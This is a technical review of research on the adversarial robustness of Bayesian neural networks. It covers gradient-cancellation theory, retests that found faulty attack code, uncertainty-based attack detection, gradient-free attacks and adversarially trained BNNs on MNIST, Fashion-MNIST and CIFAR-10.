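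For real images, the exact theorem applies to the smallest flat subspace that contains all the training data. On MNIST, some directions are at right angles to this subspace, such as those of border pixels that are black in every digit. CIFAR-10 has far more training images than pixel values per image, so its images probably span the whole space, leaving no direction for the exact theorem to cover.

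A network reaches zero loss over the whole surface only with unlimited data, and with less data the loss also rises in some directions along the surface. Another difficulty with the zero-loss argument is that a picture with zero loss has zero gradient even in a single network, with no averaging. Loss cannot be negative, so zero is its minimum, and a smooth loss has zero slope in every direction at a minimum. With cross-entropy, the loss is exactly zero only if the network gives the true class a probability of exactly 1, which needs an infinite logit. Real networks have a small positive loss and a small gradient, whose direction an attacker can still use. The Gaussian-process proof avoids this difficulty because it concerns the slope of the network's output.

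**Infinite width.** To test the effect of width, Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on a regression problem with two inputs, where all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. They trained some with HMC and others with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then measured the average slope perpendicular to the line at 70 points. In the table, σ is the BNN's assumed level of noise in the training labels.

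| Hidden units | HMC, σ = 0.4 | HMC, σ = 0.1 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The slopes were smaller in the widest networks, as the theory predicts, and smaller with HMC than with SGD. But width also reduced the slope of the SGD networks by a factor of 3.5, so the effect of width is not specific to Bayesian inference.

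The gap between HMC and SGD also has a simpler explanation. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without explicit regularisation, a weight that does not affect the fit keeps its random starting value. An SGD network's slope away from the data is then similar to that of one random draw, while the HMC result averages over many draws. A better control would be an SGD network trained with weight decay, or an average over SGD networks with different random starts.

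The assumption of an exact posterior may matter less than the others for making the gradients cancel. In the two-input example, a mean-field approximation gives w₂ the same distribution as the true posterior does. Carbone and colleagues say the posterior is probably not the only distribution whose gradients cancel. They expect bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, to fail because it creates variation along the surface instead of away from it.

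### Attacks that leave the data surface

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would describe the averaged gradient only at points on the data surface. This covers FGSM, which takes one step from the original image, but PGD computes most of its gradients at points off the surface.

A single ReLU unit shows the difference. Suppose it computes max(0, 0.2 + w₂x₂), with w₂ drawn from the same prior as before, and its output counts towards the wrong class. At x₂ = 0 the average slope with respect to x₂ is zero, as the theorem requires. The average slope is 0.05 at x₂ = 0.1 and 0.32 at x₂ = 0.3, because the unit has switched off in the draws where w₂ is very negative, and these no longer cancel the positive ones. The average output rises from 0.20 to 0.25 as x₂ goes from 0 to 0.3. Starting at x₂ = 0, FGSM would leave x₂ unchanged because the average slope there is zero, while PGD from a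 random start would find a nonzero slope and follow it.

Bortolussi and colleagues plot the same behaviour for the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network. Its average slope is zero along the line x₁ = x₂ and nonzero on either side.

An adversarial example can therefore exist near the original picture even when the gradient at that picture is zero. If an attack fails only because the gradient is zero, the network is masking its gradients in the sense described earlier. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks, but the ReLU example suggests that it covers only those that compute all their gradients on the surface.

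### Do averaged gradients shrink in practice?

Carbone and colleagues looked for the cancellation in BNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They sampled one set of networks, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, using HMC and trained another with variational inference. For each of 1,000 test images, they averaged the loss gradient over a growing number of draws and plotted its 784 components, one per pixel. Gradients from single draws were clearly larger, but by 100 draws the averaged components had settled around zero, sooner with HMC than with variational inference. In the later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues found the same trend in the overall length of the gradient on 250 test images. On half-moons, an artificial dataset with two inputs, the averaged gradients also shrank as the networks and the training set grew.

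This fits the theory, but much of the shrinkage would happen anyway. In the two-input example, the average of M draws of w₂ is typically about 1/√M in size, so it falls tenfold between 1 draw and 100. Slopes with a small but non-zero true average would shrink almost as much, until the random part became smaller than the true average. Telling the two cases apart would require adding more draws to see whether the gradient kept shrinking as 1/√M or levelled off.

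The difference between a tiny gradient and a zero gradient matters because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs. An attacker who averages over enough draws of the weights can therefore use a tiny gradient as effectively as a large one. Carbone and colleagues make this point and also ran attacks for that reason. They reported high robust accuracy, but Feng and colleagues attacked the networks successfully after correcting the attack code.

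Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory for infinite networks, but they found that the published code had the numerical overflow described earlier, which set the gradient to zero for a large share of samples. If the plotted gradients came from the same calculation, overflow would make them smaller at every number of draws. That would make the level at which they settle hard to interpret, though it would not by itself explain why they fall as the number of draws increases.

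The quality of the HMC samples is also uncertain. The settings Carbone and colleagues list for these networks include 10 leapfrog steps per draw, while the reference study of HMC on CIFAR-10 used 70,248. The networks and priors differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But with steps of 0.002 and momentum drawn from a standard normal distribution, a weight the data do not constrain moves only about 0.02 between draws. Such weights have to range over the whole prior for the slopes away from the data to cancel as the theory describes.

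### Conditions for having no adversarial examples

In an earlier paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The result does not depend on how an attacker searches for them. They count an input as adversarial only if the classifier is confident about it, for instance if it gives one of two classes a probability above 0.9.

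The first condition is that the network's output stays the same under any change to a picture that leaves its label unchanged, such as a small shift. The network must also classify all the training pictures with certainty. A network that meets both requirements will correctly classify every such variant of a training picture. Gal and Smith illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. A network whose output is unaffected by rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others correctly.

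The second condition is that the network becomes uncertain quickly enough away from the data. Gal and Smith measure uncertainty by how much the draws disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction of one draw)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when a prediction is fully certain and log 2, or 0.69, when it is split evenly between two classes. If half the draws put all the probability on one class and half put it all on the other, the disagreement is 0.69. If every draw gives 50:50, the disagreement is 0, because the draws all make the same prediction, even though the picture is ambiguous.

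The proof divides all possible inputs into two groups. Because the network's output is continuous, each training picture and each of its variants has a small ball around it in which the network stays confident and correct, so these balls contain no adversarial examples. Outside them, the second condition requires the disagreement to exceed 0.33, the entropy of a 90:10 prediction. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the disagreement, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9, and the input does not count as adversarial.

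The proof is valid, but its second condition assumes most of what the proof sets out to show. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that any such network exists. Carbone and colleagues object that nobody could check the first condition, since doing so would require knowing every symmetry of the data. The two-input classifier fails the second condition. If the training values of x₁ lie between −1 and 1, the input (10, 0) is far from the data, yet every draw gives f = 10 and the same confident label.

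The definition also excludes many inputs that a standard test would count. If a network mislabels a picture but gives its true class a probability of 0.4, Gal and Smith would not call the picture adversarial, because the prediction is too uncertain. Their theorem is more useful for a system that can leave doubtful pictures unclassified than for one that must label every picture.

Gal and Smith tested the idea on artificial digits, generated so that they could calculate how probable each image was. The HMC draws disagreed more on less probable images, but the dropout network had "holes", regions far from the data where it was confident. They then attacked the HMC network with a method that uses one fresh draw per step. The attack changed 14% of labels at a budget of 0.1 and 32% at 0.2, compared with 52% and 97% for an ordinary network.

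An attack that uses a single draw per step is weak, so the true difference may be smaller. In the control, random noise of the same size changed 10% of the HMC network's labels at 0.1 and 23% at 0.2, but only 3% of the ordinary network's labels at either size. One would expect this if many weights had kept their random prior values, as in the example with 100 unused inputs.

### What the choice of prior does

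If some weights never move far from the prior, the choice of prior should affect robustness. Carbone and colleagues need a prior wide enough to favour no network over its mirror image. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, instead used a narrow prior. Smaller weights limit how steeply a network's output can change, and Blaas and Roberts prove that a narrower prior lowers an upper bound on this steepness in mean-field BNNs.

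They trained small networks on 5,000 pictures from each of two datasets, with four different prior variances. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.1. Because the averaged gradient might be zero at the original picture, they started the attack from random points and also attacked the network at the posterior mean. The table gives the accuracy under the strongest attack, averaged over five training runs. The steepness is the largest change in the logits between any two test pictures, divided by the largest difference in any one pixel.

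| Dataset | Prior variance | Steepness | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 28.4 | 94.5% | 23.6% |
| MNIST | 1 | 55.8 | 94.8% | 30.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 224.7 | 93.3% | 20.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 26.8 | 83.4% | 6.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 75.3 | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 177.4 | 80.5% | 8.8% |

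A narrower prior made the networks less steep, but not reliably more robust. At a prior variance of 0.01, the network gave every picture the same answer. On MNIST, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.1 halved the steepness but lowered accuracy under attack by 7 points. Blaas and Roberts suggest that a narrow prior may also reduce the margin between the top two classes, so that a smaller change is enough to flip the label. Another possible reason is that the measure of steepness compares whole test pictures, so it can miss steep slopes at right angles to the data, where the networks should be vulnerable according to the theory.

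Izmailov and colleagues propose narrowing the prior only in the directions that the data leave undetermined. They give the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. Directions in which the pictures vary a lot keep a wide prior, and directions in which they never vary have a variance of only ε. In their tests this made BNNs markedly more accurate on noisy pictures, although they did not test adversarial attacks. In the two-input example, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for w₂ would mean that practically no draw changes its label when x₂ moves by 0.3. The draws are then safe because they nearly agree that w₂ is zero, the value that weight decay would have chosen.

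## The case that reported Bayesian robustness comes from weak attacks

If the weaknesses of sampled networks cancel in the average, gradient attacks should fail on BNNs, and the first experiments seemed to confirm this. Carbone and colleagues reported 97% accuracy under PGD for an MNIST network sampled with HMC. Feng and colleagues attribute such results to faulty attacks. They reran the code behind the only three claims they knew of that had public code and had not yet been refuted: the MNIST results of Carbone and colleagues, a regularised BNN, and a detector that rejects pictures when the BNN is uncertain. They then trained their own BNNs, and none classified more than 7% of pictures correctly under PGD at the standard budgets.

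### Retesting the MNIST networks

In the code for the MNIST experiments, Feng and colleagues found three of the faults described earlier. It averaged the gradients of single draws, applied softmax twice, and let numerical overflow set the gradient to zero for many pictures. With the faults corrected, the accuracies were:

| Inference method | Clean, retest | FGSM, reported | FGSM, retest | PGD, reported | PGD, retest |
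|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections may not explain the whole fall, because the retest also used a stronger attack. Carbone and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps. Feng and colleagues used 0.3 and 40 steps, and they do not report retesting these networks at 0.1.

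The original results already suggested that the gradient attacks were weak at that budget. As a control, Carbone and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 0.1. This reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0%, whereas PGD left it at 97.0%. The network classified about 95% of clean digits correctly, so PGD had apparently done no harm. On Fashion-MNIST, the variational network's accuracy was 91.6% under PGD and 74.4% under random changes. The random changes did more damage than either gradient attack on three of the four networks.

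Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the averaged gradient had vanished, as their theory predicts, but overflow would produce the same pattern. Either way, the network's robust accuracy at 0.1 was at most 85.0%, because robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change an attacker can find.

Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks and measured robustness by how little an attack changed the class probabilities. On MNIST, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, the reverse of the usual trade-off. Overflow might explain this result too. A more accurate network is often more confident, and a very confident network gives FGSM little gradient to follow. Its probabilities also barely change when its logits do, so it would look more robust by this measure even if it were not.

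In 2021, Wicker and colleagues published a method for training BNNs with certified robustness. Their code made the same mistakes, applying softmax twice and averaging the gradients. It measured an HMC network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST as 40% at an attack budget of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

### Retesting a regularised BNN

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, trained BNNs with an added penalty meant to make them more robust. Feng and colleagues found that the attack in the paper's code computed its gradient from a single random draw of the weights and, again, applied softmax twice. PGD also had a step size of at least 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1.

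With steps of that size, every pixel jumps to one end of its permitted range each time. The final picture then depends only on the last gradient, and the attack cannot settle on a value in between or build on earlier steps. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the budget and attacked the prediction averaged over 20 draws. They tested a fully connected network on MNIST at two budgets, one of them the budget at which Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit:

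| Budget | FGSM, original code | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original code | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The network was not very robust even under the original attack. Feng and colleagues say the penalty brought no significant gain, but these figures cover only networks trained with it, so they do not show how a BNN without the penalty would have performed.

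Pang and colleagues (2021) and Uchendu and colleagues (2021) also claimed some robustness for variational BNNs. Neither group released code, so Feng and colleagues could not check their attacks.

### Comparing four inference methods under the same attack

A faulty attack in an old experiment does not prove that every BNN is vulnerable, so Feng and colleagues trained BNNs with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and function-space variational inference. The last, which they describe as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, fits a distribution over the functions a network computes rather than over its weights.

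The white-box PGD attack took 40 steps, with 10 draws per step and 100 for each final prediction. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network too large for HMC, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
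|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.57% | 32.8% | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.52% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 2.6% | 0.64% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 41.9% | 0.60% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.10% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all networks on each dataset, so the BNNs had not traded accuracy for robustness or the reverse. Under PGD, the BNNs did no better than the ordinary network, and they did slightly worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues believe the remaining few per cent of accuracy under attack could be reduced to zero, but they did not try to do this.

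The CIFAR-10 results also show how a weak attack can create an apparent Bayesian advantage. Under FGSM, the function-space BNN's accuracy was nearly double the ordinary network's, a lead of 20 points, but under PGD the lead was only half a point.

These budgets are large enough to defeat almost any undefended network, so they could hide a modest advantage for BNNs at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks at a range of smaller budgets and varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy at small budgets depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, so a single BNN could beat a single ordinary network, or lose to it, by luck. BNNs had no marked lead over ordinary networks at any budget. The standard budgets can still reveal an effective defence, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy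 on MNIST at 0.3.

### Can uncertainty expose an attack?

A BNN that mislabels an attacked picture might still be useful if its predictive uncertainty is high, because a system could then refuse to classify the picture. This defence assumes that adversarial examples lie away from the training data, where predictions from different weight draws should differ. Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector based on dropout uncertainty in 2017, but Carlini and Wagner soon broke it. In 2022, Florian Tramèr showed that a reliable detector could in principle be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion would take an enormous amount of computation. A claim of reliable detection therefore needs evidence as strong as a claim of robust classification does.

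Smith and Gal (2018) concluded in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that disagreement between dropout draws was especially good at revealing attacks. They used a 50-layer network with dropout to tell cats from dogs, and compared clean pictures, attacked pictures and pictures with random noise as large as the attack's changes.

Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code. First, it left the normalisation layers in training mode and processed clean, attacked and noisy pictures in separate batches. Second, it clipped the noisy pictures to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. The clipping erased nearly all their content and made them look alike, and the network made confident predictions on them. The third error was the double softmax.

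Once they had corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance, even against an attack not designed to evade it. Disagreement between draws was no more useful than the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. They also built a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then took 40 steps to make the full network more certain. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

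The network's design may have contributed to the failure. In the code that Feng and colleagues reprint, dropout acts only on the features entering the final layer. All draws share every earlier layer, so a change to the picture that distorts those features will tend to cause errors in all of them at once.

To test how well their own BNNs detect attacks, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. They rejected the most uncertain pictures first, computed accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. They call this average selective accuracy. For a network that gets every clean picture right and every attacked picture wrong, they give a score of 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one, and 12.5% for one that rejects all the clean pictures first.

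The outer two figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the system rejects more pictures. But if a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the pictures, with r below one half, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), which is a curve. Averaging it gives

0.5 · log 2 + 0.5 ≈ 84.7%

for the best score, and by the same calculation 15.3% for the worst. A score near 15% therefore already means complete failure. Scores can exceed 84.7% if the network still labels some attacked pictures correctly.

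PGD+, their two-stage attack on the label and then on the uncertainty, takes the network's own prediction as the label to attack, so the attacker does not need to know the true one. Feng and colleagues found that it worked better than spending all 80 steps on accuracy. The average selective accuracies were:

| Dataset | Attack | HMC | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
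| MNIST | FGSM | 86.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| MNIST | PGD | 63.2% | 24.6% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| MNIST | PGD+ | 60.2% | 27.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD+ | 41.3% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD+ | not tested | 19.7% | 19.9% | 20.1% |

Detection worked against FGSM but mostly failed against PGD, even though PGD is designed only to produce a wrong label. This is probably because PGD keeps changing the picture after the label has changed. With two classes, a picture just past the boundary has a probability near 0.5 for its true class and an entropy near 0.69, the maximum. If PGD lowers that probability to 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06, and the picture looks like an easy one from the wrong class.

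HMC on MNIST is an exception. It scored 60%, about 30% of the way from the random level to a perfect score, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which pictures had been attacked. Feng and colleagues understate this when they describe all methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the HMC network scored 41%, worse than random rejection. Feng and colleagues did not run the detection test on an ordinary network, which also produces class probabilities whose entropy can be measured, so the experiment cannot show how much of HMC's score is due to Bayesian inference.

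Feng and colleagues also attacked a more common use of BNN uncertainty, rejecting pictures of the wrong kind, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Without an attack, the four methods scored about 84% on this task with MNIST, close to the maximum possible score. They then altered only the clothing pictures to make the network more certain about them. HMC's score fell to 47%, and the other methods' scores fell to between 15% and 20%. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures to reject were photographs of house numbers, scores fell from 78–81% to 15.3%, so the BNNs rejected practically all the genuine pictures before the house numbers.

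### Attacks that use no gradients

If gradients are uninformative for BNNs, an attacker can search for adversarial examples with gradient-free methods. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) tried three such methods in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. Wicker and Laurenti also helped develop the cancellation theory.

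The first method, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates each slope by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the loss responds. The second trains an ordinary network to copy the BNN's predicted probabilities, attacks the copy with PGD, and gives the result to the BNN. The third is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random changes that move every pixel up or down by the full budget, and then repeats these steps:

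1. Measure how far each change lowers the BNN's probability for the true label.
2. Pick random pairs of changes and keep the better one of each pair.
3. Combine the winners by joining part of one change to the rest of another.
4. In some of the results, reverse the direction of one randomly chosen pixel.

On networks sampled with HMC, the genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which PGD had failed. Attacks on the copied network also did considerably better than PGD on MNIST, although they did not query the BNN during the search. ZOO did about as well as PGD.

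Yuan and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks can mislead people evaluating BNNs, and point out that the HMC networks still did much better than ordinary networks are usually reported to do. They did not attack any ordinary networks. Their PGD baseline used only five steps, and they do not state the genetic algorithm's population size or number of rounds.

A genetic algorithm searches a space of 784 pixels inefficiently. If the loss were linear and every pixel mattered equally, the best of 1,000 random starting changes would increase the loss only about 12% as much as one step along an accurate gradient. Each mutation then alters a single pixel. When such a search beats PGD by a wide margin, PGD's gradients must be nearly useless, and the genetic algorithm may also have missed many adversarial examples. The copied network's success is another recognised sign of gradient masking. These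 results fit Feng and colleagues' diagnosis at least as well as they fit a claim of robustness.

Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO to argue for a broader Bayesian advantage. They found that it did much less damage to BNNs than to ordinary networks, and less to HMC networks than to variational ones. However, ZOO estimates the same slopes that PGD computes. If the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1, slightly changing a pixel leaves the loss at zero, so ZOO also estimates a slope of zero.

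Random weights can also make an attacker's estimate of the loss's slope very noisy. Suppose the attacker measures the loss with a pixel raised by 0.001 and again with it lowered by 0.001, drawing new weights each time, and each loss has a sampling error of 0.01. The estimated slope then has an error of about 7, which could easily exceed the slope itself. Using the same weight draws for both measurements avoids this.

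Bortolussi and colleagues also used a different perturbation size for each training method, chosen according to the method's average robustness, and kept those sizes for the ZOO attack. If the more robust networks faced larger perturbations, the plots understate their lead, but they can't show how large it would be if every network faced the same perturbation size.

### The remaining evidence for a Bayesian advantage

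Feng and colleagues accept the theorem for infinitely wide networks but say it does not seem to explain what happens in practice. Their evidence about accurate posteriors comes from one small convolutional architecture, because HMC on anything larger would have needed a supercomputer. They give its size as 100,000 weights, although the layers they list total more than 400,000.

Their HMC draws may also have been too similar to one another. The run in their appendix used 10,000 training digits and kept 100 draws, each after 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001. A weight that the data do not constrain would move by only about 0.02 between draws, and by about 0.2 over the whole set if its moves were random. This network's accuracy was around 96%, whereas the HMC network in the main MNIST comparison reached 99.3%, so these settings may have been used only for the retest.

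In the current version of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues report an experiment in which the draws had more room to differ. Their HMC sampler took 20 steps of size 0.025, so an unconstrained weight could move about 25 times as far between draws. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. This time they included an ordinary network:

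| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST | Variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

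The Bayesian network's 53-point lead over the ordinary network on MNIST is the best evidence so far that a Bayesian posterior can be robust without adversarial training. But the Bayesian network also loses 7 points of clean accuracy, and there is no ordinary network with the same clean accuracy, such as one with strong weight decay, to compare it with.

The attack is also poorly suited to this network, because it works poorly when the draws disagree. Bortolussi and colleagues again averaged the gradients of single draws, with 50 draws for each picture. A sampler that moves further between draws should produce more disagreement, so this attack should be weakest on the networks that best fit the theory. The retest by Feng and colleagues does not show whether the weak attack explains the robustness reported here, because it used other networks and a larger budget. A direct test would be to attack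 the averaged prediction of these HMC networks at 0.1, with logits scaled down to prevent overflow.

Bortolussi and colleagues do not cite or answer the criticism. Later researchers have responded to it unevenly. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) takes a variational BNN trained on clean MNIST digits as its undefended baseline, and its attacks include a version of PGD+ with 25 steps per stage. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which introduces a BNN designed to need little more computation than a single network, uses FGSM to support its claim of greater robustness on CIFAR-10. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, a 20-point Bayesian lead under FGSM on the same dataset almost disappeared under PGD.

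## Whether training on attacked inputs is still Bayesian inference

Plain BNNs did not withstand the attacks of Feng and colleagues, so later defences change how the network trains. Adv-BNN moves every training image to the worst point within the budget before it computes the ELBO. Liu and colleagues call this objective "an even looser lower bound of evidence", which implies it is still a form of variational inference. The objection is that maximising an altered ELBO may not bring q as close as possible to the posterior, as maximising the ordinary ELBO does.

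### Is the attacked objective a lower bound?

The log evidence log p(D) exceeds the ordinary ELBO by the KL divergence of q from the posterior. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the worst image within the budget fits its label no better than the original does. The ELBO computed on these worst images is therefore no higher than the ordinary ELBO, and is still a lower bound on log p(D). PGD may miss the worst image, but the bound still holds if the images it finds fit their labels worse overall than the originals do.

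The factor α, by which Liu and colleagues multiply the KL penalty, complicates this. The gap becomes

log p(D) − objective = KL(q ‖ posterior) + A − (1 − α) · KL(q ‖ prior)

where A is the total loss that the attacks add. With α = 1, the last term disappears and neither of the others can be negative, so Liu and colleagues are right. With a smaller α, the gap can be negative. Suppose that the budget is zero, q equals the posterior, and its KL divergence from the prior is 100. With α = 1/50, the objective then exceeds the log evidence by 98. A large enough A would make up for this, but nothing guarantees one. The claim is therefore correct for Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10, where α was 1, and unproven on the two datasets where it was 1/50.

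### What the fitted distribution approximates

A lower bound can be valid even when q is a poor approximation to the posterior. Suppose each label y is 1 or −1 and the only input is x = 0.02y, which reveals the label perfectly. A model predicts y as w·x, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a very wide prior on w. After 50,000 examples, the posterior for w is a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

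An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can reverse the sign of x, so a large w does more harm than good. Maximising the attacked objective with α = 1 gives a bell curve centred almost exactly at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A robust classifier should ignore x, but this distribution lies more than 200 standard deviations from the posterior, and more data would increase that number.

If the term added to the ELBO is the average over q of some function f(w), the result is an ordinary ELBO for a different, well-defined posterior, the original multiplied by exp(f(w)). An attack computed separately for each setting of the weights would add a term of this form. Adv-BNN instead computes a single change to each image that works against the whole of q, so the added loss depends on q itself. This suits the threat, since a real attacker also has to fool the averaged prediction, but it leaves q with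 no fixed posterior to approximate. If the attacked images were frozen, q would approximate the posterior given those images, but they change whenever q does.

### Sampling the attacks as well as the weights

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, tried to treat both sides as random. They argue that training against a single worst case leaves a network unprepared for stronger attackers, so they put a probability distribution over the attacked data. Their algorithm alternates between two random draws:

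1. Draw attacked data D̃ with probability proportional to exp( L(D̃, w) − c(D̃, D) ), where L is the network's total loss and c is a cost for changing the data.
2. Draw weights w with probability proportional to exp( −L(D̃, w) ) · p(w), as if the attacked data were real.

According to seunghan96's reading notes, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, the penalty for altering a picture is the squared L2 distance between the original and attacked versions. This makes large changes unlikely but still possible, whereas PGD with a fixed budget rules out any change beyond that budget.

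Alternating draws in this way is called Gibbs sampling. It works if both rules come from one joint distribution over data and weights, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that these two do not. If the rule for the weights is right, the joint distribution must be exp(−L) · p(w) times a function g of the data alone. To fit the attacker's rule too, g would have to be proportional to exp(2L − c), which depends on the weights. The proof does not cover one exception, in which the rules could agree because the loss is the sum of one part that depends only on the data and another that depends only on the weights. But then a given attack would do the same damage to every network, so no network could be more robust than another.

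In a small example, one picture is either clean or attacked, and two networks have equal prior probability. The fragile network has a loss of 0 on the clean picture and 3 on the attacked one, while the sturdy network has a loss of 1 on both. Attacking the picture carries a penalty of 1. After many rounds, the algorithm draws the fragile network 41% of the time, compared with 73% if it had only the clean picture. This shift towards robustness is sensible, but the combination of the fragile network and the attacked picture occurs 36% of the time just after the attacker's draw and only 6% of the time just after the network's draw. These two frequencies would be equal in a valid Gibbs sampler, so although the algorithm converges, the resulting distribution is not a posterior.

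A NeurIPS reviewer of Ye and Zhu's *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) complained that the paper did not analyse the joint posterior. The same reviewer described the method as slightly better than other adversarial learning on Fashion-MNIST and a traffic-sign dataset. Another reviewer saw little improvement and noted that the method did slightly worse at small budgets. The reviews suggest that the gain was small, although Ye and Zhu claim in their abstract that the method is superior to existing adversarial training.

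### Penalising uneven sensitivity

Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, wanted a robust BNN without the cost of attacking it at every training step. They reason that a network is fragile if its output depends heavily on a few pixels. For each training picture, they draw ten settings of the weights, compute the slope of the output with respect to every pixel, and rescale each list of slopes to an L2 length of 1. Call this direction u. They then add penalties to the loss, of which two matter most:

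- The mean penalty is the squared length of the average of u over the draws. It is 1 if all draws have the same direction and about 0.1 if ten directions are unrelated.
- The non-sparse penalty is minus the average of Σ|uⱼ| over the draws. It rewards slopes that are spread over many pixels.

The mean penalty trains the network to produce the cancellation that Carbone and colleagues expected from an exact posterior. Because the penalty depends on several draws of the weights at once, it is not an average of some function f(w), and the fitted q again has no fixed posterior as its target.

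The non-sparse penalty is an odd choice against L-infinity attacks because it favours slopes whose absolute values have a large sum relative to their L2 length. These attacks can shift a nearly linear output by ε times that sum, which adversarial training keeps small. For a given L2 length, the sum is 28 times as large when the slopes are spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels as when only one pixel has a nonzero slope. The penalty could therefore make each draw of the weights easier to attack unless the slopes also become smaller overall.

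Bender and colleagues tested the penalties at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They also tried "offline" training, which adds a fixed set of adversarial pictures made in advance on an ordinary network. The transferred pictures in the table come from public collections of adversarial examples made on other networks.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, transferred | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, transferred |
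|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6% | 57.8% | 5.9% | 58.0% |
| BNN | 0.9% | 56.4% | 5.6% | 24.5% |
| BNN with both penalties | 94.0% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| BNN with offline training | 2.1% | 93.6% | 57.0% | 84.3% |
| BNN with penalties and offline training | 95.8% | 89.9% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

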